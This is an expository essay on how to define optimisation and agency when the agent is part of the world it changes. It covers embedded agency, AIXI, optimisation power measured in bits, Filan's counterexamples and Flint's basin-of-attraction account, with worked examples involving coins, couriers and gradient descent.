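# Optimisation, Search and Agency When the Agent Is Part of the World

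## Optimisers that are part of the world they change

In mathematics and engineering, optimisation means picking the best option from a set by some stated criterion. Investors do it with trades, airlines with schedules, and statisticians with the parameters of a model. The mathematics describes the options and the criterion but leaves out the optimiser, which is the part of the world that does the optimising, as distinct from whatever it optimises. This omission usually doesn't matter. But every known optimiser, whether a brain, a computer or an engineer with a pencil, is a physical thing that obeys the same laws as the things it rearranges. Once the description includes the optimiser, some ordinary notions, such as having an option, turn out to be hard to define.

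### The textbook problem

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give the standard form:

$$\text{minimise } f_0(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_i(x) \le 0, \quad g_j(x) = 0.$$

Here $x$ is whatever one is free to set, such as an action. The function $f_0$ is the objective, which ranks outcomes, and in this form lower values are better. The other functions are constraints, which rule out some values of $x$.

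Take a courier who has to reach a depot and knows three routes. The objective is travel time in minutes:

$$f_0(\text{motorway}) = 40, \quad f_0(\text{ring road}) = 25, \quad f_0(\text{town}) = 35.$$

The solution is the ring road. If the van is too heavy for a bridge on the ring road, that is a constraint, and the solution becomes the town route, at 35 minutes. Uncertainty changes little. Suppose the ring road takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 70 minutes on the tenth. Its average is still 25 minutes, so a courier who cares about the average still takes it.

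The problem doesn't include the courier, though. Davenport and Romberg (2026), in *Introduction to Convex Optimization*, describe the decision variables as the ones "that we have control over", but this "we" appears in none of the equations. The time spent choosing a route is therefore not counted. If the courier spends fifteen minutes at the kerb comparing routes, the trip by the ring road takes 40 minutes in all, and setting off through town immediately would have been quicker.

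Somebody has also drawn up the list of options beforehand, and it stays the same while the courier thinks. The courier knows the function from options to outcomes. It gives a value for every route, including the two the courier won't drive that day, and that value depends only on the route. The figure of 25 minutes for the ring road is right only if the other couriers don't share this courier's reasoning. If three hundred of them use the same route planner and it sends them all the same way, the ring road may take 55 minutes.

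The textbook problem is still a useful tool, even for machines that are part of the physical world. Boyd and Vandenberghe mention solvers that run in milliseconds on Falcon rockets as they land. The method works there because engineers, working from outside the problem, have already specified which quantities the computer sets, which it only measures, and how the first affect the second.

### Alexei and Emmy

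Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to examine what changes when the optimiser is not outside the world it optimises. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head. If he is unsure which game he is playing, he can hold every candidate in his head and knows what any sequence of buttons would do in each. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the world he is thinking about.

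Emmy is part of the world she is trying to improve. She has no function to feed her actions into, and her decision is one more event in that world. Since she will take only one action in the end, Demski and Garrabrant find it unclear what it means for her to choose one that is better than the others.

Alexei has a mathematical counterpart in AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. At step $k$ of a life that ends at step $m$, AIXI takes the action

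$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula describes the courier's problem with a much longer list, and is easier to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that stands for one way the world might be, and $U$ is the machine that runs it. The last sum includes only the programs that, given the actions $a$, would return the observations $o$ and rewards $r$. It weights each program by its length $\ell(q)$, so that a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The remaining sums run over the observations and rewards the world might return, and each "max" picks the best action at that step.

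No computer can carry out AIXI's calculation exactly, though in Demski and Garrabrant's account AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could run. They describe the agent as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment. One consequence, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), is that an environment containing a second AIXI is too hard to compute to be among the worlds the first AIXI considers, so any guarantee that assumes the true world is among them no longer applies.

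Demski and Garrabrant do not object to idealisation as such. They argue that AIXI's failures matter, even if nobody ever runs it, because real agents must do more than solve AIXI's problem with less computation. They also face several problems that AIXI does not have at all.

An obvious repair is to have the agent treat its own actions as data and predict them by the same rules as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse this repair in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In their simplest case, the agent emits a 0 or a 1 and the world sends the same digit back. Even here, there is a sequence of actions on which the repaired agent never settles into near-certainty that the world will return its digit. This failure is less serious than it sounds, because the proof lets an adversary pick the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent's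 own choices would ever produce such a sequence. They also prove that rescaling the agent's probabilities to sum to one fixes the problem for deterministic worlds that a computer could run.

### Four complications

An embedded agent is an agent that is a physical part of its environment. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which Emmy, as such an agent, differs from Alexei:

- she has no well-defined input and output channels;
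- she is smaller than her environment;
- she can reason about herself and improve herself;
- her parts are similar to the parts of her environment.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring imagine an agent in a toy world, a cellular automaton whose cells switch on and off by a fixed local rule. The agent starts out as a square of cells on the grid. It has to preserve the pattern in one patch of the square, its "heart", which moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy. The agent has no separate channels for input and output, because neighbouring cells affect one another across the edge of the square just as they do anywhere else. Over time the agent may drift off its original cells, and it is then no longer obvious which cells to count as the agent.

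Orseau and Ring also consider worlds that contain the agent's program. For any agent, there is such a world that gives that agent a reward of 0 at every step and every other agent a reward of 1. The outcome depends on which agent acts as well as on the action, so a function of the action alone cannot describe it.

One way Emmy is smaller than her world is that her memory has fewer possible states. If her memory has 10 bits, it has 1,024 possible states, while a 30-bit world that includes it has about a billion. Each state of the memory therefore goes with about a million states of the world, which Emmy cannot tell apart using her memory alone. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) states more generally that an embedded agent's finite internal state space puts an upper bound on its capacity, and so limits how it can behave.

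A reader of the forum version of *Embedded Agency* objected that a part can in principle mirror the whole, since many fractals contain exact miniatures of themselves. Another reader replied that this needs infinitely many points, and real computers have finite memories. The reply seems right for any agent we could build.

Bayesian reasoning, the standard theory of learning from evidence, starts from a collection of possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. But Emmy cannot store even one of these worlds in full. Her world model, the internal structure she uses to work out what would follow from an action, must leave out most of the world, including most of herself.

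Alexei optimises only the game he is playing, while Emmy can also improve her own methods of thinking. If she does, she needs some assurance that the improved Emmy will still pursue her current goals. She may also be able to work out what she is about to do, and Demski and Garrabrant show that this kind of self-knowledge can lead a formal agent to choose a five-dollar bill over a ten-dollar bill.

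Emmy also cannot treat herself as an indivisible atom. The world can rearrange her parts like any others, and a process that she starts to solve part of a problem may come to work against her. AIXI faces neither problem. Nothing that happens in its environment can overwrite its policy, the rule that gives it an action for each situation, so Wyeth and Hutter call it a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's doctrine that mind and body are separate substances.

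Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these four complications as separate. Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts she can rearrange. A world much larger than Emmy has room for copies of her, and a copy that reasons as she does will make the same decision in places she can't physically reach. The three hundred couriers who share one route planner are a mild case of this.

### Determinism

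Another difficulty would remain even if Emmy were large and knew nothing about herself. Determinism is the thesis that the present state of the world and the laws of nature fix every later state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes it from fatalism and predictability, which people often confuse with it. Fatalism holds that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does, whereas under determinism the parcel reaches the depot because the courier drove it there. The laws may also fix a world's future even if no inhabitant could ever calculate it, for instance because tiny differences in the starting state grow into large ones.

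If the thesis is true, the state of the world at eight o'clock, including the courier's brain, and the laws together entail the whole state of the world at a quarter past eight, when the van is on the ring road. No other route is consistent with the laws and with how things stood at eight, and the courier can change neither. So the courier seems to have had only one option all along, with nothing to optimise. The figures for the motorway and the town route also become strange, because they describe journeys that the laws and the past had already excluded. Compatibilist philosophers deny that any of this rules out free choice.

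Whether determinism is true is an open question in physics, even though popular accounts treat quantum mechanics as a theory of chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory's central equation is normally taken to be deterministic, and chance enters through a further postulate about what happens during a measurement. Some interpretations do without that postulate.

The puzzle about options does not depend on whether physics is deterministic. A route planner on an ordinary computer is deterministic for practical purposes, since it returns the same route whenever it is given the same map and traffic data, but it still considers three routes before returning one. And if some events do happen by chance, Emmy will still perform one action and not the others, so she will have the same trouble with "better than the rest".

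### Three questions

The textbook form of an optimisation problem fits too much to settle which physical processes optimise. Boyd and Vandenberghe list some things that people model as solving an optimisation problem: individuals who maximise their expected utility, organisms that maximise their reproductive success, and electric currents that minimise the total power in a circuit. They call all but the last of these models very crude. If a good fit to the formula were enough, a circuit would have a better claim to be an optimiser than a person. A usable criterion has to refer to what the process does and how it does it, and it has to be applicable to parts of the world that nobody has labelled.

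An optimiser need not be an agent, so we also have to ask which of these processes are agents. The question is easy for Alexei because the controller and screen separate him from the game. Orseau and Ring raise it for an agent that its environment computes, where the answer can't rely on a boundary drawn from outside.

Orseau and Ring hold that an embedded agent's choices are results of the environment's computation, and that only those who wrote its initial program genuinely choose. But they add that the programmers are part of the environment too, and by the same reasoning nobody chooses anything. That conclusion is hard to accept, because comparing three routes and taking the quickest, as the courier did, seems to be choosing.

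## Optimisation judged by how unlikely the result is

One way to decide which physical processes optimise is to look only at their results. If someone empties a bag of twenty coins onto a table and every coin shows heads, we suspect that somebody arranged them, because this almost never happens by chance. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a way to quantify this improbability.

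### Optimisation power in bits

The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worse to better, and some way to count them. Optimisation power is then

$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes ranked at least as high as } x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}},$$

where $x$ is the outcome that occurred. Each bit halves the fraction, so an outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits.

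Suppose that more heads is better. Twenty coins can land in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, different ways, and the scores are as follows.

| Heads | Outcomes at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20.0 bits |
| 19 | 21 | 15.6 bits |
| 18 | 211 | 12.3 bits |
| 15 | 21,700 | 5.6 bits |
| 10 | 616,666 | 0.8 bits |

Ten heads is the most common result of a fair toss and still scores 0.8 bits, so a small positive score is weak evidence of optimisation. A large score is much stronger evidence, because fewer than one in 4,000 fair tosses would score at least 12 bits.

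The measure also fits an optimiser that has to obey the laws of physics. Somebody who turns twenty randomly scattered coins heads up removes 20 bits of disorder from the coins. By the second law of thermodynamics, at least as much disorder must appear somewhere else, such as in waste heat. Yudkowsky argues that we rank the states of the coins and don't care about the state of the heat, so the outcome can improve by our ranking without total disorder falling. If our preferences did not divide the world in this way, he argues, the second law would make optimisation impossible.

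### Which outcomes, and how likely

The figure of 20 bits depends on telling the coins apart. If we describe the same table only by the number of heads, there are 21 possible outcomes, and all heads scores $\log_2 21$, or 4.4 bits.

Yudkowsky allows outcomes to carry different weights, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Oldenziel, 2023) uses probabilities as the weights. These come from a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody acts or if the agent takes some default action. Optimisation power is then $-\log_2$ of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. This removes the arbitrary choice between counting 21 outcomes (the possible numbers of heads) and about a million (the possible sequences), because 20 fair coins all land heads with probability one in 1,048,576 either way, which gives 20 bits. But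 if each coin lands heads nine times in ten, all heads has a default probability of about 12 per cent and gives only about 3 bits.

The default is fairly obvious for coins, but not for the courier who reaches the depot by the ring road in 25 minutes. If the default is a van that turns at random at every junction, the courier scores many bits. If the default is a van that stays parked, the probability of arriving is zero and the score is infinite. If determinism is true and the default includes the full state of the world at eight o'clock, including the courier's brain, the arrival had probability one and the courier scores zero bits.

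A reader of MacDermott and Oldenziel's essay complained that, by a measure of this kind, the more we know about how an agent works, the less optimised its results become. Another reader replied that the measure concerns how surprising the outcome would be if we believed there was no optimiser. Extra knowledge makes the result less surprising to us, but it doesn't make the agent less of an optimiser. The first reader objected that, to somebody who knew everything, nothing would then be an optimiser. This doesn't seem to follow, because even somebody who knew everything could ask how likely the outcome would have been without the courier. But the default distribution then has to leave out the courier and keep the van, the roads and the traffic, so we can only construct it if we already know which part of the world is the optimiser. That is awkward for a criterion that is supposed to apply to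 parts of the world nobody has labelled. A third reader thought finding the default distribution was "the entire problem, basically".

### Choosing the ranking afterwards

A different problem arises when the ranking is chosen after the outcome is known. Suppose someone tosses the twenty coins fairly, writes down the sequence, and then ranks it above all others. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible outcomes is as good as the one that occurred, so it scores 20 bits. Any other sequence would have scored the same if it had been ranked this way.

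Yudkowsky answers with an idea from data compression. Positing a mind with a goal is worthwhile only if it shortens the total message needed to describe what happens, including the statement of the goal. Reporting one toss of the coins takes 20 bits, and so does stating which sequence the supposed mind wanted, so the hypothesis saves nothing. If somebody empties the bag fifty times and gets the same sequence every time, the hypothesis still takes about 20 bits to state but now saves 1,000. The goal "more heads is better", by contrast, is short to state however many coins there are.

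This deals with rankings that people invent after the event, but it does not exclude a bag of two-headed coins, which will show all heads every time. Yudkowsky therefore adds that there must be no better description that leaves out optimisation. Saying that the coins have two heads is a better description of this kind. In his view, describing a system by its goals is useful when we can predict where it will end up but not the steps in between.

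He accepts that this condition is more about the observer's knowledge than the physical system. A powerful enough mind could describe a human brain entirely in terms of its physical parts, without needing to mention what the person wanted. So the same brain may count as an optimiser for us but not for that mind. The condition might be a good guide to when to talk of goals, but it doesn't settle which physical processes optimise.

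### What the score leaves out

Someone who keeps emptying a bag of twenty coins until they all show heads will need about a million attempts on average, while someone who turns the coins over by hand will need half a minute. Both score 20 bits because the measure ignores the number of attempts, and one early reader complained about this. Another could not see how a high score differed from wealth or power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky did not want to equate the score with intelligence, which he defined separately as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

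Another objection is that a high score need not be evidence of an optimiser. Suppose the only person who could have touched the coins always turns every coin heads up, and we find 18 heads. The score is 12.3 bits, but the two tails show that this person did not touch the coins. To judge whether there was an optimiser, we need to know how probable the result would be both with and without one, and optimisation power includes only the probability without one.

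### The bottle cap and the liver

Under a related definition, which involves no counting, a system optimises for a goal if the goal is achieved better than it would be if the system did not exist or if its parts were scrambled at random. This definition at least refers to a particular part of the world, so it looks better suited to picking out optimisers.

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, argues that this criterion counts too many things as optimisers. His first example, which he credits to a conversation with Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. Without the cap, or with a hole in it, the water will probably evaporate or spill. The cap makes a large difference to whether the water stays in the bottle, but it isn't optimising anything. It is a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water in.

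Yudkowsky's extra condition excludes the cap, since we can describe it more simply as a rigid object of a certain shape. Filan grants this but dislikes that the condition could also exclude a system that pursues its goal clumsily, in ways anyone could predict by reading its program. It seems wrong to deny that such a system optimises just because we can predict it.

Filan's second example is therefore his own liver, which has no short mechanical description. If it stopped working, he would die and earn no more money. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. By the definition, then, the liver is optimising his bank balance. Filan thinks it is more accurate to say that the liver breaks down toxins and makes proteins and digestive chemicals.

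One reader suggested that both examples are products of real optimisers, since somebody designed the cap and evolution shaped the liver, so making a difference to a goal might be a sign that a system is downstream of something that optimises for that goal. Filan replied that natural selection and the earth's crust both make a difference to the number of Holiday Inns, and neither is downstream of a hotel chain. Another reader pointed out that the liver affects the bank balance only through its owner's health, so health is a better candidate for the liver's goal. This repair is sensible, but it needs a rule for where to stop. The liver affects health only through particular chemical reactions, and following the chain all the way back would mean that everything optimises for exactly its own immediate effects.

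### An optimiser that makes no useful difference

Filan later found a counterexample of the opposite kind, an optimiser that fails the definition. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work on moral responsibility. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot if she had decided not to. The chip never activates. Alice could not have avoided shooting Bob, but she still seems responsible for it.

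In Filan's version, he is playing Go. He imagines what would follow from various moves and plays the ones that make him more likely to win. The Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him without his knowledge, and will take over if Filan plays very badly or dies. Shin is the better player, so removing Filan or scrambling his parts would make his side more likely to win. By the definition, Filan isn't optimising to win and even looks like he is optimising to lose, though he is plainly choosing his moves in order to win.

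Optimisation power works a little better here because it can't fall below zero, so it never implies that Filan is trying to lose. But the score depends on whether the default includes Shin. If it does, and Shin would win 99 games in 100, a win by Filan scores about 0.01 bits. If the default is random moves without Shin, the same win scores much more.

Filan concludes that whether something optimises depends on how it works inside. He gives the example of gradient ascent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers in whatever direction raises some score. Anyone who reads the procedure can tell, without running it or asking what would have happened otherwise, that each step is meant to improve the score a little. Filan also wants a definition that engineers can use in practice. When they train a program to control something, they may end up with one that does its own optimising, and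 they would like to find this out from the code before they run it.

He does not supply the definition. Some later accounts define an optimiser by its internal search. Flint still defines it by behaviour, but his test is whether a system reaches its target even after a disturbance. This gives a different way to deal with the cap and the liver, and Filan thinks it probably gets the Go game right too.

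### What a defender can say

The mildest defence is that the number of bits measures optimisation but doesn't define it. A reader of MacDermott and Oldenziel compared optimisation power to length, noting that every object has a length but nobody defines an object as a thing that has one. On this view, optimisation happens whenever a system's state moves up a ranking, and the number of bits measures only how far it moved. The cap is then not a problem for the measure, though we still need another way to decide what did the optimising.

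A reply to Filan's Go case offers a bolder defence, that he has misdescribed the goal. If he only wanted his side to win, he should have let Shin play, and he fell short by not doing so. If he wanted to win by himself, or to enjoy the game, Shin could not have done that for him, so the result depended on Filan's presence. The danger is that one can always find some goal that a system serves perfectly, such as doing exactly what it does. The reply therefore allows only goals that are simple to state in some agreed language.

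This doesn't help with mistakes, as acknowledged in the reply. Imagine that Alice has spent her life in a room with one button. Everyone has told her, with abundant proof, that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but in fact it destroys them. She loves paintings, so she presses it often. If we judge by outcomes, her goal is to destroy paintings. To avoid this absurd result, we have to consider the other worlds she might have been in, given her evidence. The button does create paintings in most of them. We then need a probability for each world. We can apply our own probabilities to every agent, but then an agent that starts from different ones will look foolish. Or we can use Alice's, which we would have to extract from her head. The second option seems better, but it gives Filan much of what he wanted, because the defender now needs to know how Alice works inside.

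### Later measures

Optimisation power depends only on the order of outcomes, so an action with a lower expected value can score higher. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and are worth 0, 3 and 4 points. An action that is certain to bring 3 points scores 0.6 bits. An action with equal chances of bringing 0 or 4 points scores 0.8 bits on average, although it brings an average of only 2 points.

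MacDermott and Oldenziel tried to fix this with utilities, numbers that represent how much better one outcome is than another. Utilities, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, have an arbitrary zero and unit, so a sound measure must not change when we change the scale. They considered measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome and calculating what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. If each head is worth one point, twenty heads scores 19 bits. But if we add an imaginary disaster worth minus a million points, with no chance of happening, the score rises to almost exactly 20. They rejected the measure because an invented outcome should not affect the score in this way.

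Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects utility with bits more directly. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable states and long ones to improbable states, using $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits for a state of probability $P(x)$. Given any utility function $u$ over a finite set of states, we can choose a pretend probability distribution in which better states are more probable:

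$$P(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{u(y)}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad -\log_2 P(x) = \text{constant} - u(x).$$

Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the average description length in this code. If each head is worth one point, all tails takes 31.7 bits to describe and all heads takes 11.7, so turning a coin from tails to heads saves one bit. In Wentworth's own example, a builder turns a pile of lumber into a house, and the code gives short descriptions to worlds that contain a house.

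The equivalence is exact, but MacDermott and Oldenziel point out a flaw in using it to measure optimisation. The bits saved are the utility gained, so awarding two points per head instead of one doubles the bits saved without changing anyone's choices. Wentworth's result is more useful as a way to think about goals. It means that a system that maximises utility is making the world resemble a particular model.

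Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, bring in the effort that optimisation power ignores. They define search efficiency as

$$K = \log_{10} \frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}},$$

where $\tau_{\text{blind}}$ is the average cost for a random walk to reach the goal and $\tau_{\text{agent}}$ is the average cost for the organism. A $K$ of 2 means that the organism is a hundred times more efficient than blind search. The person who keeps emptying the bag of coins would now score zero, and the person who turns them over by hand would score well.

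Chis-Ciure and Levin's first case is an amoeba that takes about 100 seconds to follow a chemical trail to food ten cell lengths away. They estimate that a random walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, based on how fast such cells wander when there is no trail. Comparing the two times gives a $K$ of about 2.2. Another standard formula for the random walk halves the estimated time but lowers $K$ by only 0.3, so this result is fairly robust.

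The other case is a flatworm in a solution of barium chloride, which destroys its head. Within 37 days the worm grows a new head that tolerates the chemical, and the activity of about 2,700 of its genes has changed. For the blind search, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm must find the right combination of ten of these genes, out of $5.6 \times 10^{27}$ combinations, and that 100,000 stem cells each try a new one every 30 hours. This search would take about $6 \times 10^{27}$ seconds, so $K$ is about 21.

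Chis-Ciure and Levin call this baseline very conservative, but the answer depends almost entirely on the guess that ten genes are needed. If three were enough, there would be about 3.3 billion combinations, the blind search would take some 110 years, and $K$ would be 3. They do warn that $K$ is "only as good as the null model". A high $K$ also doesn't show that anything has searched. A pebble dropped into a pond reaches the bottom far sooner than it would by a random walk, without comparing any routes.

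## Optimisation as convergence despite disturbance

To measure how unlikely a result is, we need a default to compare it with, and it is hard to construct one without first deciding which part of the world is the optimiser. Flint avoids this problem in *The ground of optimization* (2020) by considering the whole physical system, including whatever does the optimising. He asks where the system ends up from many different starting states and whether interference along the way changes the outcome.

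### The definition

Flint calls something an optimising system if it tends to evolve towards a small set of states from anywhere in a larger set, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. The small set is the target set and the larger set is the basin of attraction. A perturbation is a change that something outside the system makes to it while it is running.

Suppose we seal some builders in a chamber with food, beds, a power supply, materials, a blueprint and a reason to work. Left to the laws of physics, the contents will tend towards a state that includes a house. If an intruder takes down two walls, the builders will put them back. But if the intruder scrambles the atoms thoroughly enough, no builders will remain, and the chamber will have left its basin of attraction.

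The terms come from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time, where a target set is called an attractor. Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021) gives the swinging pendulum as an easy case, because it comes to rest at its lowest point wherever it starts.

### The square root of two

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by minimising

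$$f(x) = (x^2 - 2)^2.$$

The program starts with a guess, calculates the slope of $f$ at that point and moves the guess a little way downhill. Each step replaces $x$ with

$$x - s \cdot 4x(x^2 - 2),$$

where $4x(x^2-2)$ is the slope and $s$ is the step size. This method is called gradient descent. Flint's code uses a step size of 0.001 and needs more than a thousand steps to finish. With a step size of 0.05 we can follow it by hand, and the guesses run 1.0, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410, 1.413, 1.414.

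This program recovers if somebody overwrites a variable it is using, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. If we change the current guess to 2, the next step takes it to 1.2 and the program continues to 1.414 as before. Flint argues that, given enough time, the final answer will match the undisturbed one to the last digit.

He takes the basin of attraction to be every number that the computer can represent, but this is too generous. The function has a second minimum at $-\sqrt{2}$, and some values of $x$ lead there or to neither minimum:

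| New value of the guess | Next guess, step size 0.05 | Final result, step size 0.05 | Final result, step size 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | $\sqrt{2}$ | $\sqrt{2}$ |
| 3 | −1.2 | $-\sqrt{2}$ | $\sqrt{2}$ |
| 3.4 | −3.1 | $\sqrt{2}$ | $\sqrt{2}$ |
| 4 | −7.2 | grows without limit | $\sqrt{2}$ |
| −1 | −1.2 | $-\sqrt{2}$ | $-\sqrt{2}$ |
| 0 | 0 | stops at 0 | stops at 0 |

Flint's smaller step size removes some of these failures, but −1 still leads to the wrong root, 0 still stops the program, and any guess above about 22.4 grows without limit. We could reasonably add $-\sqrt{2}$ to the target set, since it is also a minimum, but the basin would still have an edge.

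At a step size of 0.05 the edge is also complicated. A starting value of 2 leads to the positive root, 3 to the negative root and 3.4 to the positive root again, and the alternating bands get narrower as the starting value approaches 3.46. Lens designers meet the same problem. *Predictability and unpredictability in optical system optimization* (2007) reports that when local optimisation methods are tuned only for speed, starting points very close together can lead to different minima, and the basins can have a fractal-like shape. As in our example, this happens because the method jumps from one guess to the next instead of moving smoothly.

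### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Robustness is one of three scales on which Flint describes optimising systems. It measures how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A self-driving car can still find its way if somebody moves it to another street, but it may fail if a few critical bits in its computer's memory change.

Duality is how clearly a system divides into an engine, which does the optimising, and an object, which is optimised. When a robot moves a vase, the robot is the engine and the vase is the object. Such a system often copes well with changes to the object but badly with changes to the engine. One reader of Flint's essay first thought that this difference could define an optimiser, then found a counterexample. A well-built AI system should keep working when one of its servers fails, so it would also cope well with changes to the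 engine.

A system is more retargetable the smaller the change needed to give it a new target while keeping it as effective as before. A few changes to the robot's memory will make it take the vase somewhere else. A change that small generally won't make a ball in a valley roll to a different place. A tree is in between, because growing leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells. Retargetability may also help to distinguish agents from other optimising systems.

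### Valleys, trees and satellites

A ball in a valley is an optimising system by this definition. Its basin contains every position in the valley, and its target is the bottom. The ball will still roll to the bottom if we push it or lift it higher up the slope, but not if we turn it into a cube.

Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If we put a barrier across the slope, the robot can lift the ball over it, so the system is robust to more kinds of perturbation. The system also has new weaknesses. Cutting a wire might disable the robot, and reversing a sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the highest point. Flint concludes that optimisation is a matter of degree, with the ball alone near the weak end.

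The tree is his main example of a system with no separate engine. He imagines a sealed plot, 100 metres on each side, with soil, air and one tree. From a seed or a sapling, the plot tends towards one of many states in which the tree is fully grown. If we cut off a branch, the tree will grow into a different shape but still reach full size, and it may regrow from a stump. Natural selection produced the tree's ancestors, but it isn't part of the plot. DNA is a better candidate for the engine, but it can't do anything without the rest of the cell, and damage to the DNA in one cell hardly affects the tree.

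Flint excludes billiard balls in motion because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. He sees no way in which the table is robust. This seems wrong, because friction will stop the balls wherever we move them. If the target is "every ball at rest", the table converges on it as reliably as the ball in the valley converges on the bottom. The exclusion works only if the target is a particular arrangement of the balls.

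He also excludes a satellite in orbit, because a satellite pushed into a new orbit has no tendency to return to the old one. Later, though, he offers a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into and then repeats. He was right to exclude it, because an orbit without drag or engines doesn't draw in nearby paths as a limit cycle does. A pendulum clock would be a better example, since its mechanism restores the usual swing after a small push.

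One reader pointed out that the answer also depends on the choice of target and on where we draw the system's boundary. Air resistance gradually brings a low satellite down, so the satellite is an optimising system whose target is burnt wreckage on the ground, and thrusters that interfere with its fall are a perturbation. A satellite with thrusters that correct its course is an optimising system whose target is the orbit, and air resistance is the perturbation.

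### The cap and the liver again

Filan's bottle cap is a counterexample to the definition based only on what difference a thing makes. Flint excludes it because all the water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. He also gives a second reason, which he regards as a restatement of the first: if we move a water molecule outside, it has no tendency to go back in.

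The reader from the physics laboratory thought the first reason was arbitrary, since the basin could just as well include water anywhere in the room. She preferred to require a basin larger than the target and then look at how the system behaves. An ordinary cap still fails, because water outside the bottle doesn't collect inside it. A special cap that let molecules in but not out would pass, since they would all eventually end up inside. Such a cap would break the second law of thermodynamics unless something powered it, but her version is better because it relies on something we can test.

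Flint answers the liver example differently. A person who works to make money, together with the rest of the economy, is an optimising system, since the person can overcome many obstacles to a higher bank balance. The liver is necessary for this, but Flint denies that we can generally ask of each part of such a system whether it is the optimiser. He compares this to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is what really moves a car. He would instead ask whether the whole system is an optimising system.

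Filan replied that his liver clearly was an optimiser, since it reliably performs several tasks and keeps conditions in the body stable. He had asked only whether it optimised his income, and had answered no. His complaint seems fair. If we take the liver and the blood as the system and a steady blood chemistry as the target, we can use Flint's own definition to decide whether the liver is part of an optimising system.

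Dropping the question would also make it harder for engineers to do what Filan wanted, which is to tell whether a program they have trained is optimising something. It doesn't help them much to know that the program, its users and the power grid together form an optimising system. Flint accepts that the word "optimiser" is useful in designing intelligent systems, and objects only to treating it as a basic concept that always applies.

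### Is it more than an attractor?

A reviewer on the forum where Flint's essay appeared argued that the clause about perturbations is redundant. If a perturbation leaves the system inside the basin, the system will still reach the target, by the definition of a basin. If it pushes the system out, Flint's definition doesn't require the system to reach the target. The reviewer concluded that an optimising system is just a system with an attractor, which mathematicians had already defined. The reviewer also disputed Flint's suggestion that attractors involving only some of a system's dimensions might be new.

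For a single perturbation this is correct. Repeated perturbations are different, because the system may not have time to recover between them, and the size of the basin doesn't measure how fast it recovers. In the square-root program, every positive starting value up to about 15.9 leads to $\sqrt{2}$ with a step size of 0.001, but only those up to about 2.6 do with a step size of 0.05. If we add 0.1 to the guess after every step, however, the version with the larger step size corrects most of each error immediately and settles at about 1.53, while the other corrects too slowly and drifts up to about 3.15. The version with the wider basin therefore ends up much further from $\sqrt{2}$ under constant interference. So the clause does add something, although Flint would need to specify how often the perturbations come.

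The reviewer's larger complaint was that the definition omits learning. An agent can steer many possible worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. Bacteria that spread an infection may count as an optimising system, but the reviewer thought the dangers they pose need quite different solutions from the dangers posed by AI.

### How small is a small target?

The target set has to be small compared with the basin, but Flint gives no rule for measuring either. One reader noticed that we can enlarge any basin by adding dummy dimensions. For example, if we attach ten switches that reset themselves to "off" after each step to a system with one target state, the system has 1,024 times as many starting states but still one target state. It then looks like a far more powerful optimiser, although nothing interesting has changed.

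Flint can reply that the states must belong to a real physical system, so we can't invent dimensions on paper. He insists on this when discussing gradient descent, where the basin consists of physical states of the computer and not just values of a variable. But somebody could build the switches. The same reader also gave a more realistic example, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. If the variable has 32 bits, about 4.3 billion starting values lead to one result, and the program corrects any interference with the variable at its next step. We can retarget it by changing the 0 in the code to a 7. This program does very well by Flint's criteria, but hardly anybody would call it an impressive optimiser.

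The reader suggested using the simplest description of each system, but doubted that this would make the answer fully objective, since people can disagree about which description is simplest.

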